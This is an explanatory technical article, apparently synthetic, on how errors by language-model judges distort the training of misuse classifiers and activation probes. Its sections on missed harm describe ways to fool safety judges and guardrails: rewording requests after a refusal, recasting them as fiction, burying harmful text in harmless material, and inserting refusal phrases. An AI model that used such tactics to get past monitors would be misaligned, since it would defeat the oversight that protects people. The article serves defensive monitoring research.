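# Correcting for language-model judge errors when training misuse classifiers

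## How misuse classifiers learn from a language model's labels

A misuse classifier is a model that scores requests to an AI system, or whole exchanges with it, for harmful use. The operator can then block them or send them to a reviewer. These classifiers typically target requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. AI developers also train their systems to refuse such requests, but users can often get around a refusal by rewording the request, so developers want a separate check.

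To train that check, a developer needs many examples, each labeled harmful or benign. Increasingly, a second language model, the judge, supplies the labels. The developer gives the judge a written policy and uses it to classify each request. The resulting verdict, or judge label, is the training target. Judges get some requests wrong, and many of their mistakes follow a pattern, which a classifier trained on the labels will also learn. Developers can collect the labels more carefully, check a sample against human review and correct the errors, or change the training so that wrong labels do less damage.

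### Why developers use judge labels

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), Martin and Roger describe two common designs for a misuse classifier. One is a general-purpose language model with a classification prompt, which amounts to running a judge on live traffic. The other is a model trained for that one task.

The trained model can be very small. An activation probe is a small misuse classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors, meaning the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on its way to an answer. In the simplest version, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested at Anthropic, the probe averages the activations over all tokens into one vector *h*, multiplies each entry by a learned weight,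 adds the results and squashes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The monitored model computes *h* anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A pass through even the small Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion per token.

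Cost is the main reason to train a classifier when a judge already exists. A judge as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of serving each request, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). If the judge only labels training data offline, the developer pays for it per training example rather than per request, and can afford several calls for each label.

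The other alternative, human labelling, is too slow for large training sets. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained the Iris Cyber Probe, a monitor for Reflection AI's model Beam, on 1,041,072 pieces of conversation, all labelled by a judge. At one minute apiece, a human reviewer would need more than 17,000 hours to label them, and one minute is optimistic because the median conversation was 18,600 tokens long. Detection was still improving at a million labels. More data may not help every design, though. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on about a quarter of their data and found that using more did not help.

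Privacy is another reason to use a judge. A classifier does best when its training data resembles real traffic, which consists of other people's conversations. Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the user traffic in their datasets. A judge can label such data without staff reading it. Synthetic data avoids the privacy problem but is less representative of deployment. At the stricter of two alert settings, the Iris probe detected 92.1% of harmful conversations from a synthetic campaign and 72.7% of those from deployment.

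Developers can train a misuse classifier without a judge's labels. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts and the benign requests that most resemble attacks. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which describes a classifier that matches software vulnerabilities to methods of attack, treats it as an open question whether the noise in language-model labels outweighs the benefit of the extra coverage.

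### From a request to a threshold

The Iris probe is a convenient example of how labels are used in training because all its labels came from the judge. The judge divides a conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action by the AI system, and marks each chunk harmful or benign, leaving some unclear chunks unlabeled. The developers then run the recorded conversation through Beam, whose weights stay fixed, and save the activations at one layer, 5,120 numbers per token. The probe condenses these to 64 features and uses them to update a running summary of the conversation, from which it computes a score *p* for each token.

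Training adjusts the probe's roughly 350,000 parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far each score lies from the judge label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for benign). The loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

Within a chunk, the tokens with the highest scores count most. Suppose the judge has wrongly labelled a harmless question about firewalls as harmful. A probe that scores the question 0.02, which is about right, incurs a loss of 3.9, while one that scores it 0.90 incurs a loss of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the score towards the judge's wrong label, just as it would towards a correct one.

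The last step is to set the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. Alfano and colleagues set it so that the probe flagged at most 5% of benign conversations in a validation set. On separate test data, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of benign conversations. The judge also labelled the validation and test data, so these figures measure how well the probe matches the judge's labels.

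The written policy affects the probe only through the labels *y*. A larger classifier can have the policy in its prompt, but Martin and Roger's experiments suggest that it will often still follow the labels where the two conflict. They trained language models to answer a question about cyber harm, then gave them similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. The trained models still answered yes for the harmful conversations, although they had handled the new question correctly before training, because they had learned their rule from the examples. Later training on general instruction-following largely fixed this, but a developer who trains on labels alone should assume that the classifier will learn the policy implied by the labels, even where it differs from the written one.

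### Error rates and base rates

To say how wrong a judge is, one needs something to compare it with. A reference label is the label that careful human review under the written policy would give, and the usual practice is to treat it as correct. Four quantities follow from the comparison:

- The judge's false positive rate, α, is the share of benign items that the judge labels harmful.
- The judge's miss rate, β, is the share of harmful items that the judge labels benign.
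- The base rate, π, is the share of all items that are harmful.
- Precision is the share of items labelled harmful that really are harmful.

The first three determine the fourth:

precision = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

In an invented example used throughout, a developer has 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 are harmful, so π is 1%. The requests fall into four groups. Benign requests are either on ordinary subjects or on sensitive ones, such as malware or toxins. Most harmful requests have an obvious purpose. The rest are disguised requests, whose wording, framing or encoding hides their purpose so that they look ordinary.

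| Group | Requests | Judge labels harmful | Judge labels benign | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, ordinary | 900,000 | 2,700 | 897,300 | 0.3% |
| Benign, sensitive topic | 90,000 | 27,000 | 63,000 | 30% |
| Harmful, plain, sensitive topic | 7,500 | 7,200 | 300 | 4% |
| Harmful, disguised as ordinary | 2,500 | 800 | 1,700 | 68% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 37,700 | 962,300 | 3.17% |

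Across the benign rows, the judge wrongly flags 29,700 of 990,000 requests, so α is 3%. Across the harmful rows, it misses 2,000 of 10,000, so β is 20%. The judge labels 96.8% of all requests correctly, but only 8,000 of the 37,700 it labels harmful are harmful. Its precision is therefore 21%, and nearly four in five of the "harmful" training examples are harmless.

Precision is low mainly because harmful requests are rare. There are 99 benign requests for each harmful one, so even a small α produces many wrong flags. Eliminating the misses altogether would raise precision only to 25%, while cutting α from 3% to 0.3% would raise it to 73%. Harmful requests may be rarer still in real traffic, where Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume they make up a negligible share. Developers therefore worry a great deal about false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they weighted false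 alarms on everyday requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues refused 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial, whereas the invented judge flags 3.8%.

Precision also depends on the mix of data, even when the judge stays the same. Training sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful items than traffic does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and on an even split a judge with the same α and β would reach a precision of 96%. A developer who measures precision on such a set will overestimate the judge's precision on raw traffic. α and β also change if the new benign items are more sensitive than the old ones, or the new harmful items better disguised.

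### Random and systematic error

How much harm a wrong label does depends on where it falls. Suppose first that the judge errs at random, so that every benign request has the same 3% chance of a wrong flag and every harmful one the same 20% chance of a miss. Write *p*(*x*) for the true probability that a request with content *x* is harmful. The share of such requests that the judge flags is then

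α + (1 − α − β) *p*(*x*) = 0.03 + 0.77 *p*(*x*)

A classifier with enough data and capacity learns to score each request by the probability that the language model would flag it. Requests that are certainly benign score 0.03, and those that are certainly harmful score 0.80. This range is narrower than 0 to 1, but a more harmful request still scores higher than a less harmful one, so a suitable threshold separates them as well as it would with correct labels. More data makes the estimated probability more precise. Among 100 similar benign requests, the share wrongly flagged typically differs from 3% by 1.7 percentage points. Among 10,000, it differs by 0.17 points.

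A classifier can end up more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Martin and Roger had a model label a dataset after reasoning at length, trained it to give the same verdicts in a single token, and repeated the cycle five times. The final model performed almost as well as one trained on the true labels, although its own training used none of them. Manual inspection of the Iris probe's apparent false alarms likewise suggested that some were harmful cases the judge had missed. A probe trained only on the judge's labels can catch such cases if the judge labeled enough similar ones correctly.

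Systematic errors do not average out as labels are added. The chance of such an error depends on the content of the request, so α and β in the formula become α(*x*) and β(*x*), which can vary for reasons unrelated to harm. If the judge flags nearly every request that contains exploit code, including those from people patching their own software, the classifier will learn to flag exploit code too. A million more labels from the same judge will only reinforce this, because the classifier cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from a rule of the policy.

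Experiments that add artificial noise to labels need to distinguish random errors from errors on items that people read differently. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a study of systems that detect false statements by language models, corrupts 15% of the training labels in several ways. One is to flip labels at random, which is easier for a method to handle. Others substitute the verdicts of dissenting human annotators, so the errors fall on items that people disagreed about.

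### Why the classifier learns the topic

In the worked example, the judge's false-positive rate α is 3% overall, but 0.3% on ordinary subjects and 30% on sensitive ones. Its misses are just as uneven. The first thing a classifier can pick up is how a request looks, and by appearance 97,500 requests are on sensitive topics and 902,500 seem ordinary. The judge labels 35% of the sensitive group harmful, compared with a true share of 7.7%, and 0.4% of the ordinary group, compared with a true share of 0.3%.

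The training loss shows how strongly this favours a rule based on topic. The table gives the lowest average loss a classifier could reach if it had no information about a request, if it could detect only whether the topic was sensitive, and if it could distinguish all four groups.

| What the classifier can tell | Loss on judge labels | Loss on reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.161 | 0.056 |
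| Sensitive topic or not | 0.086 | 0.044 |
| All four groups | 0.076 | 0.000 |

With reference labels, detecting the topic achieves 22% of the possible reduction in loss, and a classifier has to detect harm to get the rest. With judge labels, detecting the topic achieves 88%. Words like "malware" or "toxin" are also easier to detect than intent, so the small remaining reduction in loss may not be enough for a small classifier to learn more than the vocabulary.

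Worse, a test on the judge's labels would make the topic detector look fairly good. By flagging all 97,500 sensitive requests, the detector would catch 91% of the requests the judge labels harmful and flag 6.6% of those it labels benign. Measured against reference labels, it catches 75% of the harmful requests and none of the disguised ones, and 12 of every 13 requests it flags are harmless.

Real probes sometimes misclassify text because of its vocabulary. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a probe that classed a sentence about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. Researchers compared this probe with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but this case doesn't show whether the labels caused the error, since a probe can learn such a shortcut from correct labels too. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, which are benign requests that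 superficially resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues included questions about how past security breaches worked. Hard negatives help only if their labels are right, and the judge in the example mislabels 30% of them.

The outcome depends on how the 27,000 wrong flags are distributed. If they fell evenly over the benign sensitive requests, a classifier good enough to recognise plain harm would score those requests about 0.30 and the plainly harmful ones 0.96, and a threshold between the two would work. If the flags cluster on certain kinds of request, those kinds will score close to 1, and no threshold will separate them from the plainly harmful ones. The disguised requests would be hard to catch in either case. A classifier that recognised them as a group would score them 0.32, barely above the benign sensitive ones, and one that did not would score them about 0.004, the same as ordinary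 requests.

### When the policy is unclear

A judge and a reviewer sometimes disagree without either making a mistake. Alfano and colleagues treat penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as harmful only when the purpose is offensive or malicious. A user who asks for help scanning a network may not state a purpose, so two careful reviewers with the same policy could reach different verdicts. Such cases have no correct label until someone decides how the policy should treat them, and neither a better judge nor more data will settle that.

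Unclear cases are easily miscounted as judge errors. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of safe and harmful prompts, as completely harmful, uncertainly harmful, uncertainly safe or completely safe. After the researchers merged the uncertain labels with the definite ones, the annotators' labels matched the dataset's on 72.5% of prompts. The remaining 27.5% includes both plain labelling mistakes and prompts the annotators themselves were unsure about. The worked example avoids this difficulty by assuming that all 1,000,000 requests have a clear reference label. With real data, a developer has to remove the doubtful items, or count them separately, before α and β can measure the judge's mistakes.

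## The three systematic errors of judges

Researchers who check judges against human labels repeatedly find three kinds of error. Judges over-flag, labeling benign requests harmful because the topic is sensitive. They miss harm when the wording or framing hides a request's purpose. They also change their verdicts when someone rewords their instructions, even if the underlying policy stays the same.

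Much of the evidence comes from safety testing, where the judge reads a model's response and decides whether an attack has worked. Some of the mistakes involve refusals, warnings or partial answers, which only responses contain, so they matter only to developers who label whole exchanges. Most of the judges tested are small open models or date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models probably do better. The error rates are therefore more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as estimates for a particular judge.

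### Over-flagging

A clear count of over-flagging comes from research on audio-language models, which take spoken input. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a defence to make such models refuse harmful questions, and used a judge to decide whether each response was harmful. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on human verdicts. To check it, annotators labelled 500 responses as safe or unsafe without knowing which model had produced each response, whether the defence was on, or which label the judge had given. The stratified sample covered five audio models with and without the defence, and two kinds of attack on one of them.

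| | Judge label: safe | Judge label: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human label: safe (314) | 271 | 43 |
| Human label: unsafe (186) | 3 | 183 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 90.8% of responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses (13.7%) and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). Lin and colleagues call the error one-sided because wrong flags outnumber misses by about 14 to 1 and all 43 fit one pattern. In each, the model clearly refuses, then adds harmless text on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge reacted to the topic.

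The bias is tolerable for their purposes because it makes attacks look more successful than they were, so it doesn't exaggerate how well the defence works. It is much worse for training labels. More than a third of the sample was unsafe, so 81% of the judge's flags were correct. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

All 43 mistakes involve a refusal, so they can't occur in the same form when a judge reads only requests. The usual test for requests is XSTest, a public set of prompts. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), XSTest pairs a safe prompt containing an alarming word, such as a question about killing a computer process, with an unsafe one. A judge that relies on the alarming word will flag both.

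*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose open models on 100 safe and 100 unsafe XSTest prompts. Five of them caught every unsafe prompt but flagged between 21% and 97% of the safe ones. The sixth, OLMo-2-7B, flagged only 9% of the safe prompts but missed 16% of the unsafe ones. The models did much better on ToxiChat, a set of ordinary online dialogue, where four of the six wrongly flagged less than 8%. The judge in the worked example flags 30% of benign requests on sensitive topics, which is about the rate of several of these models on XSTest. Real traffic on sensitive topics should be easier to judge than XSTest prompts, which were written to confuse a judge.

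Some models rarely over-flag on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents Arbiter, a guard model (a language model specialised in detecting unsafe content) that wrongly flags 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate for a related model. However, both models were trained on WildGuardMix, which includes benign prompts that Han, Rao and colleagues modelled on XSTest's ten categories (*WildGuard*, 2024). A low error rate on XSTest may therefore not carry over to other kinds of sensitive topics.

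The usual explanation for over-flagging is that judges react to particular words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on online comments, which are neither requests nor responses. GPT-4o was several times more likely to wrongly call a benign comment toxic if the comment contained an offensive term. About half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no such term, but this is not strong evidence against the explanation, because comments without offensive terms outnumbered those with them by more than five to one in the data.

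The topic of a discussion can slightly increase how often a judge wrongly flags benign text. Wang and colleagues took 5,000 benign comments and began each with a short phrase that placed it in a discussion of some topic. Compared with a neutral phrase, a mention of Republicans raised the share of comments wrongly flagged by 1.2 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 1.1 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.2 for GPT-4. The effect might be larger for a misuse judge when the topic is one its policy names, such as malware, but the experiment covered only politics and the workplace.

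Over-flagging is the easiest of the three errors to find in one's own data, because the mistakes are all among the items the judge flagged. In the worked example, a random sample of 100 flagged requests would contain about 79 harmless ones, 72 of them on sensitive topics.

To check that the topic is the cause, a developer can build pairs of requests that share most of their words but differ in purpose. Lin and colleagues used a language model to turn a question about making a fake bank statement into one about obtaining an official one. A judge that flags both is probably ignoring the purpose. Another test is to add a passing mention of a sensitive topic to requests already known to be benign and count how many verdicts change. Asking the judge why it flagged something is less useful. When Wang and colleagues tried it, the explanations would have fitted almost any comment.

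### Judges that lean one way or the other

Over-flagging is the main problem with some judges, but not all. Hu ran the same six models on seven public datasets, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The items include user requests, responses, descriptions of actions and statements about social groups. The table gives each model's error rates and the difference between them in percentage points. A positive difference means the model leans towards over-flagging.

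| Model | False positive rate (α) | Miss rate (β) | α − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | +77 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | +30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | +20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | −11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | −44 |

These profiles are stable as long as the prompt stays the same. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of the error rates never exceeded 1.2 points. Leaving out any one dataset did not change the main ranking of the five models or the direction in which any of them leaned. So a developer can learn which way a judge leans from a fairly small test. Hu found that 100 items per dataset were enough.

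Neither Llama nor OLMo would be usable as a judge for rare harm. At a base rate of 1%, Llama's flags would have a precision of 1.1%, hardly better than flagging requests at random. OLMo's flags would reach 4.5%, but OLMo would label more than half of the harmful items in the training data as benign.

A judge's size and model family don't determine whether it leans towards over-flagging or towards missing harm. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained in step-by-step reasoning. Its false positive rate was 17%, compared with 85% without that training, and its miss rate was 21%, compared with 8%. Two of the four guard models leaned strongly towards missing harm: Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 35%, and ShieldGemma had rates of 4% and 50%. Some of ShieldGemma's misses are differences of policy, because it covers only four types of harm. The other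 two guard models leaned slightly towards over-flagging. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards missing harm, with a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 19%.

Evidence on larger recent models is limited. To check the datasets' labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. Both models matched every label on the 25 items from XSTest, which is encouraging, but only about a dozen of those items were benign, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 10%. On the 25 items from Aegis, another safety dataset, the agreement statistics imply that each model disagreed with the published label on four or five items, while the two disagreed with each other on only one. Either some of the published labels are wrong or the two models make the same mistakes, and a person would have to read the items carefully to find out.

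### Missed harm

A judge can recognise a harmful request from what the user is asking for, or from features that usually accompany such requests, such as alarming words, a blunt demand or a hostile tone. Users can disguise a request by removing those features while keeping its harmful purpose. Some present it as fiction or role play, or claim a professional reason for it. Others encode the text or bury the harmful part in harmless material.

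Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured how much style alone affects judges' labels. They took 100 responses from a public comparison set, half of them harmful according to the majority of three annotators, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Humans then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had left the harm intact. Four judges that specialise in detecting harmful content labelled every version. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each judge missed.

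| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Turning the responses into stories raised the miss rate by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard, but didn't raise it for Llama Guard. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one accounts for two points. WildGuard's increase comes from five responses, and the smallest differences in the table aren't meaningful.

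The same three judges also flagged fewer harmless responses when they were written as stories. The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate, for example, fell from 22% to 14%. The narrative style seems to have made these judges more likely to rate a response as safe, whether or not it was harmful.

Eiras and colleagues also tested attacks that, unlike those rewrites, were meant to fool the judges. One attack surrounds the harmful response with harmless text. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, missed every harmful response under this attack, so high accuracy on ordinary text does not guarantee even moderate accuracy on disguised text.

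Refusal phrases can also mislead a judge. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes guard models that treat them as a sign of safety, so a harmful response with a refusal inserted may pass as harmless. The judge in the SARSteer experiment made the opposite mistake by flagging refusals followed by harmless text. Both kinds of judge seem to rely on surface features, but a developer can't predict from one judge's mistakes which way another will err.

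The evidence on requests is thinner. In Hu's experiment, five of the six general-purpose models missed none of the harmful XSTest prompts, which are fairly plain. The same five missed 12% to 27% of the harmful WildGuardMix prompts, many of which are written to get past safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B missed 21% of them, though it flagged 68% of the benign prompts in the same set, so a strict judge can still miss disguised requests. The two datasets also differ in subject matter, so disguise may not explain the whole gap.

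Han and colleagues made a closer comparison, between direct requests and adversarial ones. The open guard models of 2024 did reasonably well on direct requests and much worse on adversarial ones, and GPT-4 beat them on both. The researchers also checked 500 of GPT-4's labels against the majority vote of human annotators, and GPT-4 matched the majority on 92% of requests and 82% of responses. Requests may be easier to judge than responses. If so, error rates measured on responses overstate the problem for a classifier that reads only requests.

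Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts and found miss rates from 16% to 84%. A 12-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard missed 18.9% of the harm in what they call explicit categories and 83.0% in implicit ones. The first figure is close to the model's average miss rate for violence and self-harm, and the second is close to its average for harassment, profanity and threats. It missed 88% of profanity, the category where keywords should help most. These results fit badly with their suggestion that the model matches keywords instead of understanding the text. A simpler explanation is that its policy doesn't treat swearing as unsafe. Nearly three-quarters of the harmful labels come from an automatic toxicity score, so these miss rates are a poor guide to how a judge handles requests for help with weapons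 or cyberattacks.

The most pessimistic results concern responses obtained through attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five methods to get harmful answers out of four open models, ranging from asking repeatedly to automated searches for a prompt that works. A first judge flagged responses as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful by that standard.

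The researchers then tested four other judges on data balanced between harmful and harmless responses. The judges' overall accuracy was between 51% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. A different threshold would not have fixed this. On one model's responses, one judge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

Accuracy that low would make the labels almost useless for training. On balanced data, accuracy equals 1 − (α + β)/2, which gives

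1 − α − β = 2 × accuracy − 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which random errors narrow a classifier's range of scores. It is 0.77 in the worked example and would be between 0.02 and 0.18 at accuracies of 51% to 59%.

Judges are unlikely to be that bad in normal use. The human raters saw only responses that the first judge had flagged, which excluded most of the obviously harmless ones and left cases that were harder to judge. Harmful responses that the first judge missed never reached a human, so the study mostly reveals false positives and can't give an overall miss rate. The results also depend on the definition of harmful. The raters counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, and some judges may apply a stricter definition.

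The finding about agreement between judges is worrying even with those reservations. On some of the harmful tasks, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When three of the judges had all mislabelled a response, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that combining judges is not enough to fix their errors. For the same reason, a developer can't count on a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes.

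Misses are hard to find by reading labelled data. In the worked example, the 2,000 missed requests are scattered among 962,300 that the judge labels benign, so someone who reads 1,000 of these at random will find about two. Adapting the method of Eiras and colleagues to requests is more efficient. The developer takes requests that people have confirmed as harmful and that the judge catches, has a language model change their style, and asks people to confirm that they are still harmful. Any confirmed requests that the judge now labels benign are misses caused by the change of style.

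A hundred such requests would be plenty to reveal a gap as large as the one in the worked example, where the judge catches 96% of plain harmful requests and 32% of disguised ones. The test covers only the disguises the developer thought of. The developer may find real disguises among the other requests of users who have already asked for something plainly harmful, since people often rephrase a request after a refusal.

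### Verdicts that change with the wording

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. The only judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the responses that six language models each gave to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Zhang wrote 12 prompts for the judge, all of which defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

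The prompts differed in two planned ways. Half told the judge to break the response into claims and assess each one, and half asked for a single overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge the role of an expert, while the rest just described the task. Zhang wrote each of the four combinations in three wordings meant to be equivalent. The 12 prompts produced 28,812 judgments, of which 27,485 were in a usable format.

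The results varied most for the responses of DeepSeek V3. The table shows the percentage that the judge labelled harmful under each prompt.

| Instructions | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, no role | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Overall verdict, expert role | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Overall verdict, no role | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

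The share of the same responses from the same model rated harmful was 13.3% under one prompt and 37.5% under another, a swing of 24.2 points. Rewording alone, with the structure and role unchanged, shifted the rate by up to 20.1 points. Averaged over the six models, the full swing was 13.4 points and the largest swing from rewording alone was 10.8. The planned differences between prompts had much smaller effects, averaging two or three points.

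It is unclear why the third wording is so much stricter. In the prompts with an expert role, the first wording calls the judge a senior AI safety evaluator and the third a seasoned content safety specialist. Zhang suggests that such phrases set different levels of strictness, even though they mean the same thing. The results support this, since the third wording gave DeepSeek V3 the highest figure in every row, as one would expect if it had moved the line between harmless and harmful. The verdicts on GPT-4.1 moved by only 2.1 points, perhaps because few of its responses were close to that line.

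Two prompts can flag the same number of responses without flagging the same ones, so Zhang compared the prompts response by response. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical verdicts and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average over all pairs of prompts was 0.62. Because the judge labelled about 12% of all responses harmful, a kappa of 0.62 means that switching prompts changed the verdict on roughly 8% of responses.

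The size of the swing depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Category | Requests | Mean share labelled harmful | Swing across 12 prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| Other illegal acts | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

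Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests but contributes nearly four-fifths of the headline result when each category's swing is weighted by its size. Zhang thinks this reflects real ambiguity, because people can disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The judge labelled no harassment requests harmful under any prompt, so the zero swing in that category doesn't show that the judge is reliable.

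The rows for cybercrime and for chemical and biological harm matter most for a misuse classifier. Their swings of about four points are much smaller than 39.6, but can be large relative to the share of responses labelled harmful. The judge labelled an average of 5.5% of chemical and biological responses harmful, so a swing of 4.3 points could nearly double the number of harmful training examples or cut it by a large fraction.

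Different prompts gave different results in Zhang's study, but without human labels it can't show which prompt is right. The true share of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 might be close to 13%, close to 38% or somewhere else. The study also used one main judge. In a supplementary comparison of three judge models, agreement was even lower (kappa 0.47), and GLM-5 flagged the most responses. But GLM-5 received all of the third wordings, which were also the strictest when Claude was the judge, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the prompt.

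Hu ran a smaller test of wording on data with reference labels, using four models and three of the datasets. Each model leaned the same way after the instructions were paraphrased in 11 of 12 cases, but the error rates sometimes changed substantially. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the safe XSTest prompts under the original instructions and 49% under the paraphrase, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 1%. The paraphrase was clearly better here, but nobody could have known that from the verdicts without the reference labels.

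Hu also swapped the letters of the two answers, so that A meant benign instead of harmful. This reversed the direction of the error in 4 of the 12 cases. On the WildGuardMix prompts, OLMo-2-7B's wrong flags rose from 5% to 31% and its misses fell from 33% to 9%. The model was evidently biased toward one of the letters, whatever it stood for.

A developer who labels everything with one prompt won't notice any of this, because the labels will look consistent. The classifier will learn whatever level of strictness the wording happened to produce. In the worked example, a rewording that moved the judge's false positive rate on benign sensitive requests by ten percentage points would change 9,000 labels, more than the number of plainly harmful requests in the dataset. If the developer changes the prompt halfway through, similar requests will get different labels depending on whether the judge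 labeled them before or after the change.

To measure this instability, a developer can run the judge on the same few hundred requests with several wordings of the same policy, including one with the answer letters swapped, and count the individual verdicts that change. Most of the requests should come from sensitive topics, because a random sample of 500 from the worked example would contain about 450 ordinary benign requests, 45 sensitive benign ones, and only 5 harmful ones. Developers can reduce the instability when they collect labels, for instance by combining repeated judgments, but a stable verdict can still be wrong.

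## Collecting judge labels: written policies, repeated judgments and abstention

Repairing labels takes human review, so collecting better labels from the start is cheaper. Before labelling starts, a developer has to decide how to word the policy, how much text each label covers, how many judgments go into a label, and what to do when the judge is unsure.

### Writing the policy

Published definitions of harm categories are often only a sentence or two long. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, covers content that "gives advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts". It isn't obvious whether a security course that demonstrates an attack counts, so different judges will label it differently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) argues that when two models read the same definition and disagree,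 the developer should ask what the definition leaves out, not which model is right.

Their answer, which they developed at Cisco, is the constitutional specification: a long document for each category of harm, which the judge reads in full with every conversation. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Its central parts are:

- Required elements. Harassment needs a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, such as threats or a sustained campaign. Each element has its own exclusions, so abuse aimed at a chatbot has no real target.
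- Decision logic. A flowchart takes the elements in order, and the judge doesn't flag the conversation if any of them is missing.
- Boundary notes. These are rulings on cases close to the edge of the category or to a neighbouring one, such as hate speech.
- Worked examples. Each gives a conversation, its labels and the reasoning that leads to them.

Every category has two labels. The intent label records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and the content label records whether harmful material appeared. A user who asks for a defamatory message and gets a refusal has shown harmful intent, but the conversation has no harmful content. A summary of a forum thread may contain harmful content even if the user asked for it innocently. A classifier that reads only requests needs the intent label. For whole exchanges, having both labels might prevent the mistake of the SARSteer judge, which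 flagged refusals on harmful subjects, because a judge can mark the request as harmful without marking the response as harmful.

To improve a specification, Berlin and Swanda have models from several vendors label real conversations, then collect the cases where the models disagree. For each disagreement, an AI agent finds the unclear passage in the specification and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects. The models then label the same conversations again to check that the change worked without causing other problems.

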